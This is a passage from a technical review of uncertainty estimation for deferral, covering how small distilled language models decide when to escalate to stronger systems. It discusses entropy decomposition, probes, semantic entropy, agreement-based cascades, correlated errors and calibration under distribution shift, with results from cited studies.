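*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was correct, so it represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of model represents the epistemic part, and it grows as the models disagree more. Here are three cases with two models and a yes-or-no question.

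| Model 1, probability of yes | Model 2, probability of yes | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The pooled prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the total uncertainty is always one bit. That bit counts as entirely aleatoric in the first row, entirely epistemic in the second, and about half of each in the third.

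This works for the coin but can fail for the product. If both models are students too small to compute the fourth digit, both will output 0.5, and the formula will label the uncertainty aleatoric even though the amplified system could remove it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call such error invisible because it comes from a capacity limit shared by all the models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, make a similar criticism of other methods that separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

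Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated how the error that disagreement reveals and the error it misses change with model size. Their fitted curves for DataDecide, a family of open language models, trained on the Dolma text collection, imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the revealed error by about 30% and the missed error by about 45%. The estimate depends on how much of the loss they assume no model could remove, but the pattern held in every family they fitted. Disagreement therefore reveals the smallest share of the removable error in small models, and distilled students are usually small.

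### A larger model as the reference

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, compared a small model with a much larger one instead of with its peers. The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be unsure how to continue either phrase. The researchers label its uncertainty epistemic if the large model is confident about the next token, and aleatoric if the large model is also unsure.

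Their main small model was LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and the large ones had 30 and 65 billion. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorised it. They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, then kept those for which the large model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same range as the small model's. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two groups apart using only the small model's activations.

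| Test text | AUROC, 30-billion reference | AUROC, 65-billion reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The probes trained only on Wikipedia, so the last three rows show how well they transferred. A threshold on the small model's own entropy scored just 0.54 on Wikipedia, but this is a weak baseline because the researchers had restricted entropy to a narrow band. Across all tokens, the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. For a stronger baseline, the researchers retrained the small model's last layer to match the large model's probabilities, a limited form of distillation. A threshold on the resulting entropy scored 0.63 and 0.66. The small model's activations thus contained much more information about what the large model could resolve than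 its output probabilities did, even after this retraining.

These scores overstate how well a probe would do in use. The test left out tokens on which the large model was moderately sure. With those included, accuracy for the 65-billion reference fell from 85% to about 75%. The test sets also contained equal numbers of both labels, unlike ordinary text. A probe on a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, another family of open language models, scored 0.87 on Wikipedia but only 0.67 on code, with a 12-billion-parameter model as the reference.

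The labels record whether the large model is confident, not whether it is right. They also count a question as aleatoric when the large model is uncertain only because it lacks the answer. Ahdritz and colleagues treat these cases as noise, but the label is correct for deferral, because calling the large model would not help. In IDA, a designer could train a similar probe with the amplified system as the reference. Where someone can check whether that system corrects the student's errors, the result of that check would be a better label.

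Ahdritz and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't use the large model. They added one of the small model's guesses for the next token to the end of the text, placed the result before the original text, and ran the small model again. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked knowledge and to ignore it if several next tokens were truly possible. The method scored between 0.68 and 0.71 with the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 0.53 to 0.54 with Pythia models, which is barely above chance, so it is not yet reliable enough to use.

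### Routing on the removable part

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn the distinction into a choice among three actions. Let I be the loss that even the stronger system would incur on an input, and R the extra loss from using the student's answer instead. A call to the stronger system costs α, and abstaining costs β. The expected costs are

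- answer: I + R
- escalate: I + α
- abstain: β

and the router picks the lowest. I appears in both of the first two lines, so escalating beats answering only when R > α. If the loss just counts errors, R equals t(x) − s(x), and this is the best deferral rule with a third option added. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.3, the product costs 0.5 to answer and 0.05 to escalate. The coin costs 0.5 to answer, 0.55 to escalate and 0.3 to decline, so the router declines it.

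To estimate I and R, the method needs examples that several people have labelled independently. Suppose a student gives a group of inputs a probability of 0.5 each. If the annotators split evenly on every input, all of the loss is irreducible. If they are unanimous on every input, with "yes" on half the inputs and "no" on the rest, a stronger system could remove all of the loss. With one label per input, these two cases look identical. The idea builds on *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), which gives conditions under which such an estimate is accurate on average within each group of inputs.

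In their experiments, Peale and colleagues grouped inputs by the student's predicted class and its confidence. The coin and the product would fall into the same group, so the router would treat them the same way. Their guarantee therefore compares the router with the best router that uses only the student's prediction. To separate the coin from the product, a router needs some other feature of the input, such as the activations that Ahdritz and colleagues used, and enough labelled examples in each of the finer groups.

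On synthetic data, the router clearly beat one that escalates the inputs with the highest total uncertainty. On three real datasets, one of photographs and two of sentence pairs, its advantage mostly disappeared once the student was calibrated. Inputs with more irreducible loss also tended to have more total loss, so both rules escalated much the same inputs. Peale and colleagues suspect that the training process or their way of grouping inputs causes this correlation. Letting the router abstain was more useful. On one set of sentence pairs, as the penalty for abstaining changed, the three-way router kept its overall penalty about as low as the better of two simpler rules, one that could only answer or escalate and one that could only answer or abstain.

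Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found a similar limit when a language model hands cases to human experts. The model predicted how 100 annotators would split on each of 3,113 sentence pairs, and a small regression estimated how far to trust each prediction. Sending experts the tenth of pairs with the most epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the tenth with the most total uncertainty. But sending them the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, statistically tied with the 15.0. The regression's trust estimates were about the same for every pair, so the ranking by epistemic uncertainty also mostly followed the label counts.

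In Lail's other experiment, which had known answers, the model predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The model's stated confidence was useless by comparison, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die and 15 when it was detailed enough for an almost exact prediction.

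So far, separating the two kinds of uncertainty has clearly helped on constructed data, while simpler rules have done about as well on real data. Part of the reason may be the choice of data. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, assumes that its question sets contain little ambiguity and treats what remains as negligible. If every question has one clear answer, a router has no inherently uncertain questions to avoid sending to the stronger system. Both systems may still fail on some of the same questions, and the second term of Bouchard's identity penalises this overlap.

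### Whether the distinction is well defined

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, or the uncertainty a model would still have after seeing unlimited data, and these need not be equal. The average entropy in the formula above is only an estimate of the third. They show that this estimate can be far off when data are scarce, even for very simple models whose calculations are exact.

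The definitions can also contradict one another. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain of a different answer. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if measured by disagreement between the models, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain plausible. They also discuss a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. The leftover error is irreducible if only straight lines are allowed, but reducible if curves are allowed too. Whether a small student's error on the product counts as reducible likewise depends on which models the definition allows.

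Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty are incompatible. One defines it as the mutual-information term, and the other as whatever uncertainty more training data would remove. Suppose a coin toss fixes a hidden bit. Every training example is of one type, with random labels unrelated to the bit, and the test question is of another type, whose answer is the bit. The whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic under the first definition but not under the second, because more training data would remove none of it. A single labelled example of the second type would remove all of it. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to some way of acquiring information.

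Bickford Smith and colleagues ask for a loss function and a definite account of where new information comes from. A deferral rule has both, since its loss function penalizes errors and calls, and its new information comes from one call to a particular amplified system. The designer needs to know what that system has that the student lacks, t(x) − s(x), and can estimate this from inputs that both have answered, without settling what is inherently random. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) takes a similarly practical view in engineering, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it.

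The relative notion gives different advice from the textbook one. An amplified system made only of calls to the student's own model has more computation than the student but no more facts. Whether a source removes the uncertainty depends on the question:

| Question | More calls to the same model | A search of recent documents | A reply from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fourth digit of 4,837 × 6,291 even? | yes | no | no |
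| What did the city council decide last night? | no | yes | no |
| Does "next Friday" mean this week or next? | no | no | yes |
| Will this fair coin land heads? | no | no | no |

Uncertainty about the council's decision is epistemic, but escalating it to that amplified system would waste the call. The classification also has to change with the systems. If the next amplified system includes a search tool, the same question becomes worth escalating, so a router or probe trained in one round of IDA may be wrong in the next.

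### When the request is ambiguous

Suppose that on a Wednesday a user writes "remind me next Friday", and that 60% of people who write this mean the Friday nine days away. The student picks that date and is wrong 40% of the time. An amplified system with the same information can do no better, however many calls it makes. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.05 for a call and 0.10 for a question to the user, then the expected penalty is 0.40 for answering, 0.45 for escalating with one call and 0.10 for asking, assuming that the user's reply makes the date clear.

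Kirchhof and colleagues point out that follow-up questions blur the two categories, because the uncertainty is irreducible given the conversation so far but reducible if the chatbot asks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule by which an agent asks its best available question if the expected value of the information outweighs the disruption of interrupting the user. That question need not be about what the agent is most uncertain of. A shopping agent may have no idea which colour of shirt the user wants, but if the shop sells only white ones, the agent should ask about the size.

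A single confidence score is not enough to choose the right action, because it falls both when a task is hard and when the request is unclear. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts an agent to report two numbers at each step: its confidence in its chosen action, and how much critical detail the request lacks. When the second number reaches a threshold, the agent asks the user. Matsnev tested this with five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing necessary details from half of the requests.

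The measure was F1, which combines the fraction of the agent's questions that were warranted with the fraction of unclear requests that it asked about. On the household tasks, average F1 was 73% higher than for an agent that reported a single confidence score, and 36% higher than for one that could also see its past scores. These are relative gains over weak competitors. When half the requests are unclear, an agent that asks about every one has an F1 of 0.67, so a percentage improvement does not by itself show that the agent asked about the right requests.

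Models that decide for themselves when to ask for clarification may rarely do so. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper told models which piece to place, and some of the instructions fit more than one piece. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification so rarely that the study could not establish whether they did so on the ambiguous instructions.

In IDA, many of the student's questions are subquestions that another model call wrote while splitting up a larger problem. If a subquestion is worded ambiguously, the student could return it to that call, which has the missing context. If the student escalated it instead, the amplified system would use many calls to answer one guess at its meaning.

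## Disagreement among models and among repeated answers

A student that gets 4,837 × 6,291 wrong may give a different wrong product when asked again. A designer can notice that without knowing the right answer. Deferral based on disagreement has four steps:

1. Obtain several answers to the same input.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Measure how far they agree, for example by the share of answers in the largest group or by the entropy of the groups.
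4. Return an answer from the largest group if agreement is high enough, and escalate if it is not.

Grouping is simple when the answers are letters or numbers. For sentences, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, with ten samples per question, it detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. The grouping can also go wrong, as in one of the paper's examples, where it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and made a correct answer look uncertain.

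### What each source of answers can reveal

The answers can come from independently trained copies of one network, from different small models, or from repeated samples of a single student.

The use of independently trained copies goes back to deep ensembles, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed as a way to estimate uncertainty. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training data in a different order, and the ensemble averages their predictions. The copies tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere. On ImageNet, five networks together had a 19.1% error rate, compared with 22.2% for one. When networks trained on images of digits had to classify letters, the ensemble's uncertainty rose with the number of networks. The networks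 agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Small models vary in architecture and training data, so disagreement between them can expose gaps that all copies of one model would share. They may also disagree only because one of them is weak.

Repeated sampling measures only the uncertainty in the student's own output distribution. If a student gives a wrong letter a probability of 0.97, five samples will all return that letter 86% of the time. For one-letter answers, sampling also takes many calls to estimate probabilities that a single call already supplies. It helps more with long answers, where many wordings and lines of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion and a single call doesn't give that conclusion's total probability.

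Repeated sampling would catch the student described earlier that guesses the middle digits of a product and then writes "Confidence: 0.99". If it guesses four digits at random, the chance that any two of five samples match is about 0.1%. This works only if the samples are random, because a student that always picks its most probable digit returns the same wrong product every time.

Repeated samples also disagree when the answer is random, such as the result of a fair coin flip, and escalating to a stronger system is useless there. Independently trained copies of the model at least allow the entropy split described in the previous section.

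### Semantic entropy in very small models

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The question had four options, and the right one was B. The model answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which suggests complete certainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. The groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

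−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92 bits

This is the highest value possible with five samples and four options. It exceeded the threshold of 1.343 bits, so the system escalated the question to a 3-billion-parameter model, which answered B.

Mudgal set the threshold at 1.343, the average semantic entropy of calibration questions that the small model got right. That average is high. Five samples split three, one and one among three answer letters give 1.37 bits, so the samples were scattered even on questions that the model answered correctly.

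The two entropies in the example are hard to reconcile. Mudgal attributes near-zero token entropy to tokens with probabilities above 0.999. At that level, three of five samples would differ from D about once in a hundred million questions. Mudgal does not explain the discrepancy, so the example is useful for illustrating the calculation but is weak evidence that token probabilities miss uncertainty.

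The full study covered seven pairs of models on five question sets, and every small model had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 combinations, whether or not the answers were right. The table shows the average change in accuracy when questions were escalated based on semantic entropy.

| Small model | Stronger model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
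| SmolLM2-360M | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | +20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | +18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | SmolLM2-1.7B | +3.0 |
| Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B | −3.0 |

Escalation used more tokens than a single answer in all 35 combinations, typically about 640 per question compared with 2 to 120. Gemma3-1B repeated the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and it never escalated.

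Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions. Gemma's accuracy on one question set fell by 10 points even though the system escalated nothing, which shows how noisy the results are. The study also has no comparison with escalating the same number of questions at random. On one question set, the best pair escalated 80% of the questions, and sending that many to a much stronger model would have raised accuracy however the system chose them.

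### Whether a second reading is worth its cost

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) offers better evidence for general claims, with 8,398 multiple-choice questions for each of two small models. Entropy over the probabilities of the answer letters alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.682 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.767 for Qwen3-1.7B. The token probabilities of very small models can therefore help detect errors, at least when they are measured on the answer itself.

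Asking the question again with the options shifted by one place worked better. Scoring each answer by the probability it received the second time gave AUROCs of 0.732 and 0.809. On a question about developed countries, the smaller model gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.97 at first, but only 0.29 after the options were shifted. Changing the input in a way that should not affect the answer can therefore expose errors that repeated sampling with the original wording would rarely reveal.

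Checking a model's answers with a compressed copy of the same model added almost nothing to error detection. For Qwen3-0.6B, the check had an AUROC of 0.684 because the copy had low confidence on mostly the same questions as the original. With very heavy compression, the AUROC of one disagreement measure fell to 0.41, worse than chance, because a copy that answers almost at random disagrees most strongly with the original's confident answers, which are more often right.

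Khan and T also simulated escalating questions from the smaller model, which answered 49.5% correctly, to the larger one, which answered 67.5% correctly. Escalating 20% of the questions gave an accuracy of 53.0% when they chose the questions at random, 53.9% by entropy and 56.7% by the second reading. But the second reading requires an extra small-model call on every question, and a call to the larger model costs only 3.2 times as much. For the same total cost, a system using entropy, which requires no extra call, could escalate 51% of the questions and reach 61.3%.

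That result depends on the stronger model using few resources relative to the student. In this pair, a second reading of every question uses as much as escalating 31% of them. If an amplified system used as much as 100 student calls, a second reading would use only as much as escalating 1% of the questions, and a better ranking could easily justify that.

### Small models that vote

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts several existing models at each level of a cascade. If a large enough share of them give the same answer, the cascade returns that answer. Otherwise, it passes the input to the next level. The method needs no training, and its voting version needs no access to the models' probabilities.

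A deferral rule is called safe if the small models answer incorrectly on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. With a safe rule, the cascade's error rate is at most ε higher than the large model's alone. The cascade makes an error only when it accepts a wrong answer from the small models, which happens on at most ε of inputs, or defers an input that the large model gets wrong. Because ε is a share of all inputs, if ε is 5% and the small models answer half of the inputs, they could be wrong on 10% of those answers.

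Kolawole and colleagues set the threshold with about 100 labelled examples and found that more examples changed it little. A sample of that size is enough to set a rough threshold but not to give a strict guarantee. Even with no accepted errors in 100 examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, according to the bound used in selective prediction.

They assumed that an ensemble uses no more computation than one of its members, and found that the cascade was usually one to two points more accurate than the best single model for the same amount of computation. They also estimated hourly rental costs with cheaper hardware at the lower levels. This estimate counts only the level that finally answers each input, although a deferred input has also used the earlier levels. The fourth column below adds the cost of those earlier levels, using the same prices and shares.

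| Task | Answered at the first level | Published cost ($ per hour) | Cost with all levels used | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 73% | 0.79 | 1.20 | 2.49 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 52% | 0.74 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| SWAG (sentence completion) | 71% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Twitter financial news (sentiment) | 65% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

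The cascade is still cheaper on every task, but the saving falls from 43% to 12% on ImageNet and almost disappears on the financial news. Savings can be larger when the price gap between the small and large models is wider. In the experiments with commercial language models, the three small models together cost $0.58 per million tokens, and the largest costs $5.00.

Voting requires answers that match exactly, so *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) extends the idea to free text by measuring similarity instead. Each small model writes a response, and an automatic measure scores its similarity to the others. The cascade returns the response with the highest average similarity if that average is above a threshold, and otherwise calls Llama 3.1 70B. The table compares this method with deferral based on one small model's token probabilities.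 Both cascades had a compute budget of 40% of what the large model needs to answer everything.

| Task and measure | Agreement among small models | Token probabilities of one small model | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage), accuracy | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| News summaries, overlap with a reference | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English, translation score | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
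| TriviaQA (questions from memory), accuracy | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

On SQuAD, the three small models have 14% as many parameters as the large one. If computation is proportional to parameters, the budget allowed the cascade to defer about a quarter of the questions. Part of the cascade's advantage comes from picking the best of three responses rather than from deferring the right questions. The differences on summaries and translation are small.

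Agreement did worse on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few words long and most of the small models lacked the knowledge. The models disagreed so often that their disagreement carried little information. But a weak model can still help. When Soiffer and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model only to check translations by a 1.5-billion-parameter one, their agreement was a better guide to when to defer than the larger model's own token probabilities.

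### Errors that models share

Models can all agree and still be wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard with four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

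Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. In one pair, where the developer had built a vision model on a related language model, the two gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

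Two hypothetical student models each answer 20% of four-option questions wrong. If the system escalates whenever they disagree, it misses an error only when both choose the same wrong option.

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Errors the system misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 33% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 12% | 60% | 7.2% |
| 18% | 97% | 17.5% |

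In the last row, disagreement catches only about an eighth of each student's errors.

Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer sometimes lost the vote.

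Students distilled from one teacher have a further reason to err together, because they train on the same wrong answers. Escalating to that teacher would not correct those errors, so failing to escalate matters only when the students share an error that the teacher does not make. If two students guess the middle digits of a product, they will disagree and the system will escalate. But if both have learned the same faulty shortcut, such as dropping a carry, they will agree on the wrong product, and so will repeated samples from either one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

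A designer who wants useful disagreement should therefore vary more than the random seed. Students with different architectures, or trained on different decompositions of the same questions, are less likely to learn the same shortcut. This requires extra distillation runs in every round of IDA.

### What distilling an ensemble discards

Running several models on every input takes a lot of compute, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested distilling an ensemble into one network. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the ensemble's average prediction, which does not show whether the members agreed. As in the earlier examples with two models, the average can be the same whether all the members' predictions are uncertain or the members give opposite answers with high confidence, so the student cannot learn to tell the two cases apart.

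Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, proposed training the student on every ensemble member's predictions. For each input, the student outputs a distribution over possible predictions, which is wider the more the members disagree. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) adapts this to models that write sequences of tokens. Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, instead gave the student a shared network with a separate output for each member, so a single call returns a set of predictions to compare. According to *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025), distilling the average of the members' predictions into a single small network performs poorly because the ensemble's uncertainty is hard to transfer, and one remedy is to distil into an ensemble of students.

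These methods can pass on disagreement only if the ensemble members disagree. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) notes that they are useful only when the members make diverse predictions and are not overconfident. With a single teacher, there is no disagreement between members to lose, and the student may keep the teacher's overall uncertainty. In the simple classification tasks of *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), students trained only on the teacher's top answers closely matched the teacher's average entropy.

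A designer can also train a small network to predict how much a model's repeated answers would vary. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, drew 32 answers to each training question and trained such a network to predict the distribution of their meanings from the model's internal activations. The trained network estimates the spread before the model writes anything. On TriviaQA, its AUROC for predicting wrong answers averaged 0.708 across the models they tested, compared with 0.699 for measuring the same kind of spread directly from 32 samples. On MMLU, the network scored 0.623 and direct measurement scored 0.647.

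Full semantic entropy did better on both, scoring 0.804 and 0.663, but it needs the full set of samples for every new question. A simple probe trained on whether the model's answers were right scored 0.771 and 0.679 in a single pass. If checked answers are available, a designer should train the probe on them directly, because they also include errors the model makes consistently.

When no checked answers are available, an add-on in IDA should learn from the student's own samples, because disagreement among runs of the amplified system shows only which questions are hard for the teacher.

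## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A student's training loss measures error only on the inputs in its training data. Suppose two students train on sums of up to 29 digits and give the same answers with the same confidence on all of them. On a 40-digit sum, one might report a confidence of 0.3 and the other 0.99, and nothing in training favours the lower figure. Such a sum is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the student's training inputs. A student is more likely to be wrong on these inputs, so deferral matters most there, but its confidence on them is largely arbitrary. Thresholds, probes and learned deferral rules have the same weakness, because designers usually fit them to familiar examples too.

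### Confidence far from the training data

In classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a large class of networks, confidence rises towards certainty as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region, every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α.

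1. The points αx lie on a straight line outwards from the origin.
2. Every region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the line stays in one of them.
3. In that last region, each score changes at a constant rate along the line. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the leading class pulls ahead of the others without limit.
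4. The softmax turns gaps between scores into probabilities, so the leading class's probability approaches 1.

For example, if two classes have scores of 0.3α + 1 and 0.2α + 4 in the last region, the first class has a probability of 0.5 at α = 30, 0.95 at α = 60 and 0.999 at α = 100. Dividing every score by a fixed number, as the usual calibration method does, only means that the network reaches the same confidence at a larger α. Networks whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples give all classes nearly equal probability far from those examples.

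The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness, or language models, which read tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But classifiers can still be overconfident on inputs within the permitted range. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until four ordinary classifiers were 99.9% confident, then moved the pixels back into the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still received a confidence above 95%.

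Overconfidence is less extreme on ordinary unfamiliar pictures. The classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on pictures from CIFAR-100. Its confidence fell far too little on the last two sets, since the right labels for them were not among the ten it could give.

### Early measurements of calibration under shift

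Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. They compared ordinary networks with two remedies: rescaling the outputs by a single number fitted to undistorted images, and averaging ten independently trained networks. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the distorted sets.

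| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Rescaled outputs | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Rescaling worked well under mild distortion but poorly under heavy distortion, and on ad-click data it did worse than no correction. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the inputs moved further from the training data.

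Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied how unfamiliar inputs affect a confidence threshold in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and a second set it had never seen. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. If the stronger system is always right, and calling it is worthwhile only when the student's chance of error is above 30%, the student should answer these SQuAD questions itself and hand over the unfamiliar ones. A confidence threshold can't separate the two groups because the model gives both the same probability.

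When all the test questions came from one source, the student's plain confidence score worked about as well as the more elaborate method that Kamath and colleagues proposed. The score could still rank answers within each source, but it was less reliable when sources were mixed, because the same score corresponded to different levels of accuracy on different sources. A deployed student usually receives questions from a mix of sources.

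### Recent measurements in language models

Small language models still show this pattern. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters to extract the names of people, organisations and places from about 1,000 sentences of company filings. They then tested it on filings, financial news and general tweets. The table shows how well three confidence signals separated correct extractions from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

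| Signal | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Probability of the name's own tokens | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The signal that worked best on familiar text worked worst on both unfamiliar kinds, probably because most of the output consists of brackets and labels, which the model writes with near certainty whatever the text. Agreement among samples changed least across the three sources and was much better calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.1 on each. But on news and tweets, accuracy dropped in the bin with the highest agreement. The model tended to label prominent capitalised words as names, and it did so in all five samples.

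On filings, keeping only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the share containing an error from 34% to below 2%. On news, the share fell from 59% to between 15% and 25% when only a small share of sentences was kept. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal could be used to identify a reliable subset large enough to be useful. The tweets were an extreme test because they differed from filings in topic and date as well as style. They are also easy to handle by deferral once they are recognised, since the student should hand over every one.

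When an image model abstains on the inputs it is least confident about, its accuracy on the remaining inputs can fall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and aerial images, measured how much accuracy improved when models abstained on the least confident 10% of inputs. The gain shrank to zero as the distribution shift grew, and it became negative for the most overconfident models. Those models were right more often on the inputs they would have handed over than on the rest.

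Probes trained on a model's internal activations can lose even more predictive power than plain confidence does on unfamiliar inputs. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models judge whether their own programs were correct and trained probes to predict whether each verdict was right. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on programming puzzles had an AUROC of 0.699 on new puzzles but 0.480, slightly worse than chance, on practical tasks that call software libraries. Verdicts on those tasks are harder to predict, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because a probe trained on the practical tasks scored 0.639 and the model's plain confidence scored 0.552.

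Changing the programming language did less damage. The average AUROC of the Qwen3-Coder probes fell from 0.761 to 0.668, still above the 0.643 for plain confidence. Campos and colleagues also tried probes restricted to the few directions in the activations that control the verdict. They found these directions by copying part of the activations from one program to another and checking whether the verdict changed to match. These probes kept an AUROC of 0.728 after the change of language, but the method gave no reliable advantage for the second model, gpt-oss-20b, or for the change from puzzles to library tasks.

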